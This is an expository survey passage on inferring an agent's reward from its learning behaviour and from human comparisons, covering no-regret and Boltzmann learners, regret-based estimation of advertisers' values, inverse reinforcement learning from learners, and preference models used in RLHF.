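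Suppose a film viewer picks evenly among thrillers, comedies and westerns for the first month, then settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. An observer who assumes the viewer is optimal must conclude that the viewer likes all three genres equally, because the viewer picked all three. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and pools the whole record will underestimate how strongly the viewer prefers thrillers. Leaving out the first month would help, but the observer would have to know when the learning stopped, and the early picks may contain information the later ones lack.

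### Discovery, practice and changing tastes

The viewer's picks could have changed for several reasons:

- They were discovering what they like. Their true rewards $R$ stayed the same, but their estimates $\hat R_t$ improved.
- They always knew what they liked but became more skilled at finding it, so their reliability $\beta_t$ rose.
- Their tastes changed, so the true rewards $R_t$ were different by the end.

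We can't tell from the picks alone which of these happened. For a Boltzmann-rational viewer, the probability of picking genre $a$ on night $t$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\hat R_t(a))$ for discovery, $\exp(\beta_t R(a))$ for growing skill and $\exp(\beta R_t(a))$ for changing tastes. If the estimates $\hat R_t$, the reliability $\beta_t$ and the tastes $R_t$ all start at zero and grow at the same pace, all three explanations give the same probabilities each night.

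The difference matters to an assistant that could have chosen the film on the first night. A thriller was already the best choice if the viewer's tastes were fixed, but if their tastes changed later, it would have served a preference they didn't yet have. Ratings given straight after each film might show which is true, since a viewer with fixed tastes should rate the first thriller about as highly as the hundredth. Most research on learning agents assumes that the true reward is fixed, so it doesn't address this question.

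### A learner and a predictor

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this assumption in their 2026 paper and ask what an observer can then be sure of inferring. A learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward it gets. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and at each step $t$ it estimates the true reward function $R^*$ from the actions so far, producing $R_t$. The learner learns over a single run of $T$ steps, without discounting. The simplest version has only one state, so the learner chooses from the same actions every time.

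They study two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner does nearly as well, on average, as if it had known the best action from the start. Its regret is the total reward it has missed:

$$\mathrm{Reg}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\max_a R^*(a)-R^*(a_t)\big]\le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)=\sqrt T$, for example, the learner misses at most 10 in its first 100 steps and 100 in its first 10,000, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The definition doesn't specify how the learner achieves this.

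The other kind of learner converges to Boltzmann behaviour. At each step it chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\hat R_t(a))$, and its estimates $\hat R_t$ approach the truth quickly enough that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\hat R_t(a)-R^*(a)\big|\le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows no faster than some power of $T$ below 1. This learner never becomes perfect. Even once it knows its rewards exactly, it goes on choosing worse actions at a steady rate, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ (unless all actions are equally good). A Boltzmann learner is therefore not a no-regret learner, and results about one don't carry over to the other.

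The predictor's success depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0.9 for comedies and 0 for westerns, and the predictor estimates 1, 0 and 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would score this in three ways, from the least demanding to the most:

- The best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under the estimate. Here it is 0, because thrillers really are the best choice.
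- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, compares the Boltzmann policies that the two reward functions produce. With $\beta=1$ it is about 0.08.
- The largest error in any single reward is 0.9, for comedies.

They add up each measure over all $T$ steps, and the predictor succeeds if the total grows more slowly than $T$. They also prove that it makes little difference whether the predictor has to give an estimate at every step or only at the end. Their results are:

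| | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-regret learner | possible | impossible | impossible |
| learner converging to Boltzmann behaviour | conjectured | conjectured | possible |

### What a no-regret learner reveals

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the predictor can simply copy. At each step it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess costs at most 1, because there is nothing yet to copy. Every later guess costs exactly what the learner lost one step earlier. The total is therefore

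$$D_{\mathrm{BR}}\le 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[\max_a R^*(a)-R^*(a_t)\big]\le 1+f(T).$$

A recommender that used this method would still suggest a western the night after the viewer tried one. The theorem guarantees only that the total loss from such suggestions is little more than the total loss from the viewer's own experiments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for environments with several states, where the predictor copies the learner's last action in each state and the number of states replaces the 1. This bound can fail if a wrong move can't be undone. Suppose the first step leads permanently either to a room worth 1 per step or to a room worth nothing. Their measure replays the whole run using the predictor's guesses, so a wrong first guess loses 1 at every later step.

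No predictor can guarantee that it will learn more than which action is best. To prove this for three genres, consider a viewer who watches a thriller every night. This viewer has no regret if the true rewards are 1/3 for every genre, and none if they are 1 for thrillers and 0 for the rest. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the predictor must make the same estimates. But the two reward functions differ by 2/3 on thrillers, so each estimate must be wrong by at least 1/3 for one of them. Over $T$ nights, the total error averaged across the two cases is at least $T/3$, so it must be at least $T/3$ in one of them. The two reward functions also produce different Boltzmann policies, so the predictor can't guarantee a small error in estimating the policy either.

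The viewer in this proof isn't really learning, because they choose the best genre from the first night. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some no-regret learners reveal their other preferences, but it does show that an observer who wants to infer them has to know more about the learner than that its regret is low.

### Learners that settle into Boltzmann behaviour

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying everything, so the predictor can learn about every action. Once the learner knows its rewards, it chooses action $a$ with a probability $p(a)$ that satisfies

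$$\log p(a)=\beta R^*(a)-\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the same for every action. The predictor doesn't know $p(a)$, but it can use $p_t(a)$, the share of steps so far on which the learner chose $a$. Subtracting the average logarithm removes $Z$:

$$R_t(a)=\frac1\beta\Big[\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big],$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The estimated rewards always average zero, which settles the constant that behaviour can't reveal.

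With $\beta=1$, the viewer's eventual habits give:

| | Frequency | Logarithm | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrillers | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.828 |
| comedies | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.135 |
| westerns | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.963 |

The average logarithm is −1.339, and subtracting it from each row gives the last column.

The formula uses the whole record, including the month when the viewer picked evenly. If that month lasted 30 nights and the viewer then kept to the habits above, the average frequencies would give these estimates:

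| | Thrillers | Comedies | Westerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 100 nights | 0.55 | 0.03 | −0.57 |
| after 1,000 nights | 0.80 | 0.12 | −0.91 |
| true rewards | 0.83 | 0.14 | −0.96 |

The early picks make the viewer's preferences look weaker than they are, but the effect fades as the record grows.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any reward is at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects chance variation in the learner's choices and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. The second is the learner's average error so far. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt T$, the predictor's total error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error per step goes to zero.

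Both terms are divided by the probability of the rarest action, so the bound is weak when the learner hardly ever takes some action. If the viewer watches two westerns in 1,000 nights instead of one, the estimated gap between westerns and thrillers changes by $\log 2\approx0.69$. A 601st thriller would change it by less than 0.002. The bound also excludes errors made before the learner has tried every action, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. With a long list of films, that period could be most of the record.

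The predictor must also know $\beta$ to get the scale of the rewards right. If the learner becomes more reliable over time, no single value of $\beta$ will fit the whole record. In environments with several states, the predictor applies the formula separately in each state and recovers differences between action values, but it still can't detect potential shaping.

For the Boltzmann policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some predictor's total error grows no faster than $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$ in the single-state case, with a similar bound for several states. The table also lists finding the best action as an open problem, but their theorem about rewards partly solves it. If no estimated reward is wrong by more than $e$, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. It is still unknown whether a predictor can avoid the heavy penalty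 for rare actions and the wait until the learner has tried everything.

### Advertisers who are learning to bid

An observer can learn more from a no-regret learner by calculating the payoffs its other options would have given. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, do this for advertisers who bid to appear beside search results. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, so its profit depends on its bid, its rivals' bids and the value $v$ it places on a click. Economists usually infer $v$ by assuming every bidder already responds optimally to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser's average regret is at most some small number $\epsilon$.

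For every fixed bid $b'$ that the advertiser could have used throughout, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the average number of extra clicks it would have brought and $\Delta C(b')$ the average extra cost. Low regret means that

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le\Delta C(b')+\epsilon\quad\text{for every }b'.$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for an extra \$50, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks but saved \$30. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between \$1.50 and \$2.50 to it. If the advertiser could have up to \$10 of regret a day, the range widens to between \$1 and \$3.

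These inequalities, like Afriat's, may have no solution. If the 20 extra clicks would have cost only \$20, the higher bid implies a value per click of at most \$1, but the lower bid still implies at least \$1.50. The observer can then look for the smallest regret that makes the record consistent, which is \$5 a day, at a value of \$1.25 per click.

This method gives a range of possible values even for an advertiser that never changes its bid. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the observer knows the reward function apart from one number. To know this much, the observer needs the auction rules, the rivals' bids and the click probabilities, all of which the search engine has. Making a weaker assumption about behaviour reduces precision only slightly. When clicks and costs vary smoothly enough with the bid, the error in the estimated set of values and regrets falls as $N^{-1/3}$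 for $N$ sampled auctions, apart from a logarithmic factor. An earlier method that assumed an equilibrium had the same rate without that factor.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's Bing. They chose nine advertisers' accounts in one industry whose bids changed often, in some cases several times an hour, and so were probably set by algorithms. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid. For every listing, they found the value that minimized regret, measured as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid.

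About 30% of the listings had near-zero or negative regret. Regret can be negative because an advertiser who changes a bid at the right times can do better than with any fixed bid. For the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the value the method inferred.

Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the listings with high regret as still learning. A poor bidding algorithm or a change in the value of a click during the week could produce the same figures. They themselves suggest that the value changed for a few listings whose average bid was above the inferred value. The inferred value deserves less trust when an advertiser has missed 40% of the available profit, because the assumption of low regret is then doubtful. The advertisers' true values weren't in the data, so the 60% figure can't be checked against them.

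*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies the same idea to 120 bidders in an experiment, searching for each bidder's value between 1 and 60. For each bidder but one, whose best values ranged from 49 to 52, a single value gave the least regret. So the method usually gives a unique answer in practice, though that answer can still be wrong.

*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) estimates both the advertiser's value and the rule it uses to update its bids. On another large set of Bing data, its method predicted bids about as well as standard forecasting methods when conditions stayed similar, and better when they changed. This is some evidence that the estimates capture more than bidding habits.

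### Inferring the reward from successive improvements

If an observer knows how a learner improves, each change in its policy is evidence about its reward. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner makes "soft policy improvements". It works out the soft value of each action on the assumption that it will follow its current policy $\pi_1$ afterwards, then switches to

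$$\pi_2(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

They prove that one such step is enough to recover the reward up to potential shaping. One reward that explains the step is

$$\bar R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s'))\big].$$

In the two-state world, reward 1 gives 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner starts by choosing at random. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$, a single improvement makes it move from A to B 61% of the time and stay in B 81% of the time. The formula then gives rewards of −0.92 for staying in A, −0.27 for moving to B, 0.01 for staying in B and −1.64 for moving to A. These values look unlike reward 1 but differ from it only by shaping, so the right anchor actions would again be enough to recover it exactly.

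In a small grid, Jacq and colleagues observed a learner whose score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 after one policy improvement. An agent trained on the reward they inferred scored 5.68, the highest possible. The observer knew exactly both policies, the dynamics, the discount factor and $\alpha$.

They then gave the observer only 1,000 observed steps after each improvement and the wrong value of $\alpha$. They also tried learners that improved in other ways. The observer's agent did better than three of the four learners the observer watched. It scored slightly worse than the fourth, which used a standard algorithm called Q-learning, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

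In three of four simulated robot tasks, the observer's agent improved on the learner's last observed performance. In the fourth, a one-legged robot called Hopper had to learn to hop, and the agent did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer treated lying on the ground as rewarding.

Many modern learning algorithms instead adjust the parameters of a policy in whichever direction increases the expected return fastest. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume this and take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Each update then satisfies

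$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\psi_t\,\omega,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the policy's parameters, $\alpha_t$ is now the learning rate, $\omega$ holds the unknown weights, and $\nabla_\theta\psi_t$ records how each parameter affects the expected total of each feature.

Suppose a racing driver cares about speed and skids. Entering corners faster by one unit adds 2 to total speed and 1 to total skids, while braking earlier by one unit takes 1 off each. With a learning rate of 0.1, the driver lowers the entry speed by 0.1 and brakes earlier by 0.2. Dividing by the learning rate gives two equations:

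$$2\omega_{\text{speed}}+\omega_{\text{skid}}=-1,\qquad-\omega_{\text{speed}}-\omega_{\text{skid}}=2.$$

The solution is a weight of 1 for speed and −3 for skids. If both adjustments had affected speed and skids in the same proportions, the equations would not have had a unique solution. Ramponi and colleagues require a full-rank condition to exclude such cases. Once the driver stops improving, the right-hand sides become zero, and weights of zero fit as well as any others.

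When the observer sees only trajectories, it has to estimate the policies, the learning rates and the weights. It can't recover the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights and halving the learning rates gives the same updates. This method found a good reward for Hopper, where the earlier one had failed. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because Ramponi and colleagues restricted the reward to two suitable features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the earlier method had to learn the reward as a neural network.

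If the policy changes after every attempt, it is hard to observe enough behaviour from each policy. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, group neighbouring attempts and treat each group as if one policy had produced it. Larger groups reduce the error from chance but mix policies that differ more. The agent's learning rate must therefore be small, and the observer must know it. The reward, however, can take any form that a neural network can represent.

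Krishnamurthy considers an observer who sees the successive parameter settings of many gradient learners with random starting points. Dividing each change in the settings by a step size gives a noisy estimate of the slope of the expected reward at the setting before the change. The observer can't choose where to measure the slope, so its algorithm gives more weight to measurements near the setting it is currently examining. In the long run, the algorithm visits each setting with a frequency proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. If one setting's expected reward is 1 higher than another's, the algorithm visits it about 2.7 times as often.

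This recovers the value of each strategy as a whole, not the reward for each step, so it doesn't show how the strategies would perform under different dynamics. But the algorithm keeps a constant step size, so old observations lose their influence and it can follow an objective that changes over time. It is the only one of these methods designed for changing preferences.

### When learning reveals more than the finished policy

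Once an optimal agent has finished learning, its choices no longer show how bad the rejected options are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that the agent's earlier exploration can reveal this. They take up a question Stuart Russell asked in 1998, whether one can infer a reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Their learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards, and the observer sees its choices but not the rewards.

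One algorithm for this problem tries every remaining option in turn. It drops an option when its average reward falls behind the leader's by at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has tried each one. With $T=10{,}000$, an option that the learner drops after 200 tries was behind by about 0.61 at that moment. One that lasts for 800 tries was behind by about 0.30. An observer who knows the algorithm can therefore estimate the size of each gap from a single run, although the finished policy would show only which option won.

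The learner's own evidence limits how accurate the estimate can be. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the expected number of times the learner tries the option. A learner that quickly gives up on bad options has less regret but also reveals less about them.

The observer also has to know the learning algorithm in some detail. Guo and colleagues show that a natural estimate based only on how often the learner tried each option has an error that doesn't go to zero, however long the run. For some no-regret learners, an observer can't infer anything about the size of the gaps between the options' rewards. For example, one such learner explores at random for a fixed period, then commits to whichever option did best. Its exploration doesn't depend on the rewards, so an observer can learn only which option it chose.

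A Boltzmann learner is different because its finished behaviour already reveals the gaps between all its options. The learning phase mostly adds error to the frequency estimator, as in the viewer's first month. Soft policy improvements likewise reveal the reward only up to shaping, which is no more than the final policy reveals under the maximum causal entropy model. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping the reward changes none of these improvements, so watching more of them doesn't help.

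While learning, an agent can enter situations that it later avoids. Ramponi and colleagues point out that a driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations that an expert would rarely meet. An observer who sees how the driver's behaviour changes afterwards can learn which situations to avoid, whereas a record of expert laps might not include them at all.

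## Comparisons and demonstrations as evidence

An observer can find out how a driver feels about skidding towards a barrier by showing them two recordings, one with a skid and one without, and asking which is better. Developers of language models collect this kind of evidence on a large scale. People read two answers to the same request and pick one, a program fits a reward function to their picks, and the developers further train the model to give answers with a high reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the usual reference for it is a 2017 paper by Christiano and five colleagues.

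Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis contrast static choices like these with the choices IRL studies, which an agent makes in a changing environment. A person who picks between two recordings has nothing to plan, so the observer seems to need fewer assumptions about how well that person plans.

The usual behavioural model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If two recordings $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ have returns $G(\zeta_1)$ and $G(\zeta_2)$, the person prefers the second with probability

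$$P(\zeta_2\succ\zeta_1)=\frac{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_2))}{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_1))+\exp(\beta G(\zeta_2))}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with returns in place of action values. Solving it for the difference in return gives

$$G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If a person prefers the second recording 73% of the time and $\beta=1$, the inferred difference in reward between the two recordings is $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx1$. With $\beta=2$, the same answers imply a difference of about 0.5.

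### What comparisons leave open

In the two-state world, an agent with reward 1 and an agent with reward 2 behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9. A single comparison between two one-step clips, one of the agent staying in B and one of it leaving, can distinguish the two rewards. A person with reward 1, which gives 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, prefers the clip of staying 73% of the time. A person with reward 2, which gives 2 for staying and 10 for leaving, prefers it about once in 3,000 comparisons.

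Clips also show what happened after each action, so comparing them can distinguish the viewers who pressed the "surprise me" button equally often although one loved thrillers and another loved comedies. The thriller lover, who values a thriller at 4 and a comedy at 0, prefers a clip in which the button played a thriller to one in which it played a comedy 98% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips of every length exactly determine the reward for every possible step, if the observer knows $\beta$. Their proof compares each one-step clip with an empty clip, which has a return of zero, but it is hard to imagine asking a real person whether they prefer a clip to nothing. If all the clips have the same length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the answers.

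That constant matters in tasks that can end, because it can give the agent a reason to prolong them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that learning from comparisons in such tasks gave catastrophically poor results unless they added a stopgap to deal with the constant.

Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined. If every trajectory starts in A and runs forever, each has the same return under rewards 1 and 2, because shaping changes a return only by the potential of the starting state. Comparing trajectories that start in different states can reveal the difference. Starting in B and staying there is worth 1 more than starting in A and moving to B under reward 1, but 11 more under reward 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons then leave undetermined only shaping with the same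 potential at every possible starting state and changes to the reward for steps the agent could never reach.

People who compare answers from a language model usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves one unknown constant per prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same ambiguity. It assumes that the trained policy $\pi$ maximises reward minus $\alpha$ times its KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the implied reward is then

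$$R(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be anything. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 afterwards. With $\alpha=1$, their rewards differ by 1, but they could be 0.38 and −0.62 or 100.38 and 99.38. This does no harm when the model only has to choose an answer to a given prompt. In a long conversation, though, the model's answers affect what the user asks next, and the comparisons don't show which prompts are worth reaching.

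### Why an order is not enough

If a person compares outcomes without ever making a mistake, their answers reveal only how they rank those outcomes. Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show why this is a problem. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or toss a coin, winning a prize on heads and losing 10 on tails. If the prize is worth 11, the gamble is worth $0.5\times11-0.5\times10=0.5$ on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should refuse it. In both cases the person ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so no number of error-free comparisons between these outcomes can show whether the agent should gamble.

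Mistakes solve the problem in theory, because a person mistakenly chooses nothing over a prize of 9 more often than over a prize of 11. At $\beta=1$, however, this happens only about once in 8,000 comparisons for the smaller prize and once in 60,000 for the larger. A much less reliable person, with $\beta=0.1$, would choose the prizes over nothing 71% and 75% of the time, and a few thousand answers would be enough to distinguish the two cases. As with demonstrations, this works only if the noise has the assumed form.

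Comparing longer clips sometimes reveals more about the reward. If a person is exactly indifferent between one step of action $b$ and two consecutive steps of action $a$, then $b$ must be worth $1+\gamma$ times as much as $a$. Skalse and colleagues describe one environment where ties like this determine everything except the scale of the reward, and another where any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero leaves the comparisons the same.

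Asking about the gamble itself is simpler. Somebody who prefers the coin toss to the safe option reveals that the prize is worth more than 10. Comparisons between lotteries over whole trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, the shaping described above and the rewards for unreachable steps. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero and unit.

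### The two methods side by side

| | Demonstrations (IRL) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | what an agent does in each state | which of two recorded or described outcomes a person prefers |
| What the observer must assume | how the agent plans, what it believes about the dynamics, its discount factor and how reliable it is | how judgements depend on reward, how noisy they are and, for clips of several steps, the discount factor |
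| What stays ambiguous | noisy agent: shaping and redistribution; optimal agent: any optimality-preserving change | noisy answers about clips of every length: nothing about possible steps; noisy answers about whole trajectories: some shaping; error-free answers: at least the scale, and sometimes everything but order and sign |
| Whether the reward carries over to new dynamics | no guarantee | noisy answers: yes, for steps the recordings covered, at the same discount factor; error-free answers: no guarantee |

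Comparisons do better in the last row because a person can judge an outcome without knowing how likely it was. If the film service changes the odds on its button, each viewer still thinks the same of each film. But recordings can't cover steps that never happened. Once somebody locks the door out of B, the agent can try to leave and stay in B, which none of the old clips show. The observer would have to stage that event or describe it to the person.

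With unlimited data and correct models, noisy comparisons of clips reveal everything that demonstrations reveal about possible steps, and more. With limited data, a demonstration can be much more informative than a comparison, because a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, while a choice of one route from a thousand can convey almost ten.

### Treating both as choices

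Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of evidence with one formula. They assume that a person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal C$, and that a "grounding function" $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory for the robot. The person then chooses with probability

$$P(c\mid\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp(\beta G(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp(\beta G(\psi(c')))}.$$

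In a comparison, $\mathcal C$ contains the two recordings. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. Neither case needs translation, but switching a robot off does. The person can press the switch or do nothing, and these options translate into the robot stopping where it is or carrying on with its plan. If the person presses the switch, the robot can infer that they thought its plan was worse than stopping.

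The set of options also affects what an instruction means. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given.

An observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities under the same reward, assuming the person's choices are independent once the reward is fixed. The observer can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also puts both in one framework, but describes each by the set of rewards it leaves possible.

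Comparisons and demonstrations aren't equally trustworthy, even though they share a formula. Researchers know the options in a comparison because they are on the screen, but they have to guess which options a demonstrator had. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference. The bus passenger who didn't own a car is an example. When chance plays a part, a demonstrator also chooses only actions, not a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of the formula that uses action values for this reason, but it again requires knowing what the person believes about the dynamics.

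The formula also faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the opposite reward, which it excludes only by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. This requirement is an assumption about the person, though it is easier to accept when they are choosing between two short clips than when they are planning a career.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People may not judge clips by their return at all. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of cars. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

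They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\zeta)=\sum_t\big[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

One experiment tested the regret and return models by teaching people the rewards in a game about a delivery van and asking them to compare short drives. Across 1,812 answers from 50 people, the regret model gave a typical probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the return model and 50% for guessing (average prediction losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model described these people better than the return model did, but neither predicted their answers well.

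The regret model also learned good policies from fewer answers. With enough data, both models did well, although Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the return model. Without those comparisons, the return model had done worse than a random policy.

In theory, judging by regret solves the problem of the gamble. With a prize of 11, gambling is the right decision, so someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of a lost gamble to one of the safe option. With a prize of 9, the safe option is right, so they prefer it even to a winning gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are always enough to determine the best policies, even if the person makes no mistakes and the observer doesn't know the discount factor.

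But comparisons lose much of their appeal if people judge by regret. The person now has to know the best way to act, so the observer must again assume that they plan well. The ambiguity also returns. Somebody who judges the clips of staying in B and leaving it by regret prefers staying 87% of the time under both reward 1 and reward 2, because leaving adds 1.9 to the regret under each. Skalse and colleagues prove that the quantities regret adds up determine the reward only up to shaping and redistribution, the same ambiguity that a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour leaves. If people judge by regret, then, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and a reward inferred from their comparisons is no safer to reuse under new dynamics than one inferred from demonstrations.

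*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by return. In the two-state world, the algorithm would infer rewards of 0 for the best actions, −0.9 for staying in A and −1.9 for leaving B, up to a constant. A machine trained on these rewards would still go to B and stay there. But if the shortest route through a maze were later blocked, the machine could go wrong, because the first step of the detour would still carry the penalty that was correct when the shortest route was open.

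Researchers can also train or prompt people to follow a chosen preference model, instead of looking for one that already describes them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this. Showing people each clip's return or regret moved their answers towards whichever was shown. Training people to calculate one or the other also worked, although the rewards learned from people trained to use return were comparatively poor. Changing the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

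Training is the most practical of these methods if it carries over to new tasks, because displaying a clip's return requires already knowing the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game about a spaceship. Training people to judge clips by return still had an effect, but training them to judge by regret did not, probably because they found it too tiring.

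They also separate regret from a third possibility, that people judge how much a clip improved the agent's prospects, luck included. Someone who judges this way prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying none, while someone who judges by regret prefers not buying one. These models largely coincide when the task ends after a language model's single answer. The differences matter more when people compare long pieces of work by AI agents, where a sensible approach can fail or a reckless one succeed.

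### Raters who disagree

Pooled answers don't show whether the variation is within people or between them. A 73% preference for one answer may come from one person who wavers, or from 100 people of whom 73 are certain of that answer and 27 are certain of the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard method as fitting a random utility model to a population. The model adds a random shock to each answer's reward, and econometricians use the same shocks to represent an individual's changing tastes.

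Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data "hidden context". They prove that when the comparisons cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each option wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people:

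- two prefer red to green and green to blue;
- three prefer blue to red and red to green.

Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted reward ranks red first even though three of the five people like blue best. If the blue supporters lied and said they preferred green to red, blue would rank first, with 6 wins to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

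The ranking can also be wrong about what would benefit people most. In one example, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 by having to read the information, and the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, so the chatbot should include it. But the response with the information loses 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is $\log4\approx1.4$ lower than the alternative's.

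A better algorithm couldn't fix this using the same answers. If the low-income students gained only 1, they would give the same answers, but the average effect would be −0.6 and the chatbot should leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always determine which option has the higher average utility. They also prove that the fitted reward ranks the options correctly if the hidden differences have the same distribution for every option and that distribution isn't too unusual. These conditions might hold for small differences of taste in writing style, but they fail for the grants, which matter greatly to a few students.

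Noise within each person limits the damage. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each rater's own answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and proves that the best option's average utility is at most

$$\left(\frac\beta2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the option with the highest Borda count. This is about 1.17 for $\beta=1$ and 25 for $\beta=10$. In the classical theory of voting, where people state their rankings without error, there is no limit. It matters which option comes first because RLHF moves towards the Borda winner as developers relax the penalty for departing from the original model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why chatbots often sound like a safe average, since the Borda count favours options that few people rank low.

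As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a well-known set of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and they left out of the training data which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

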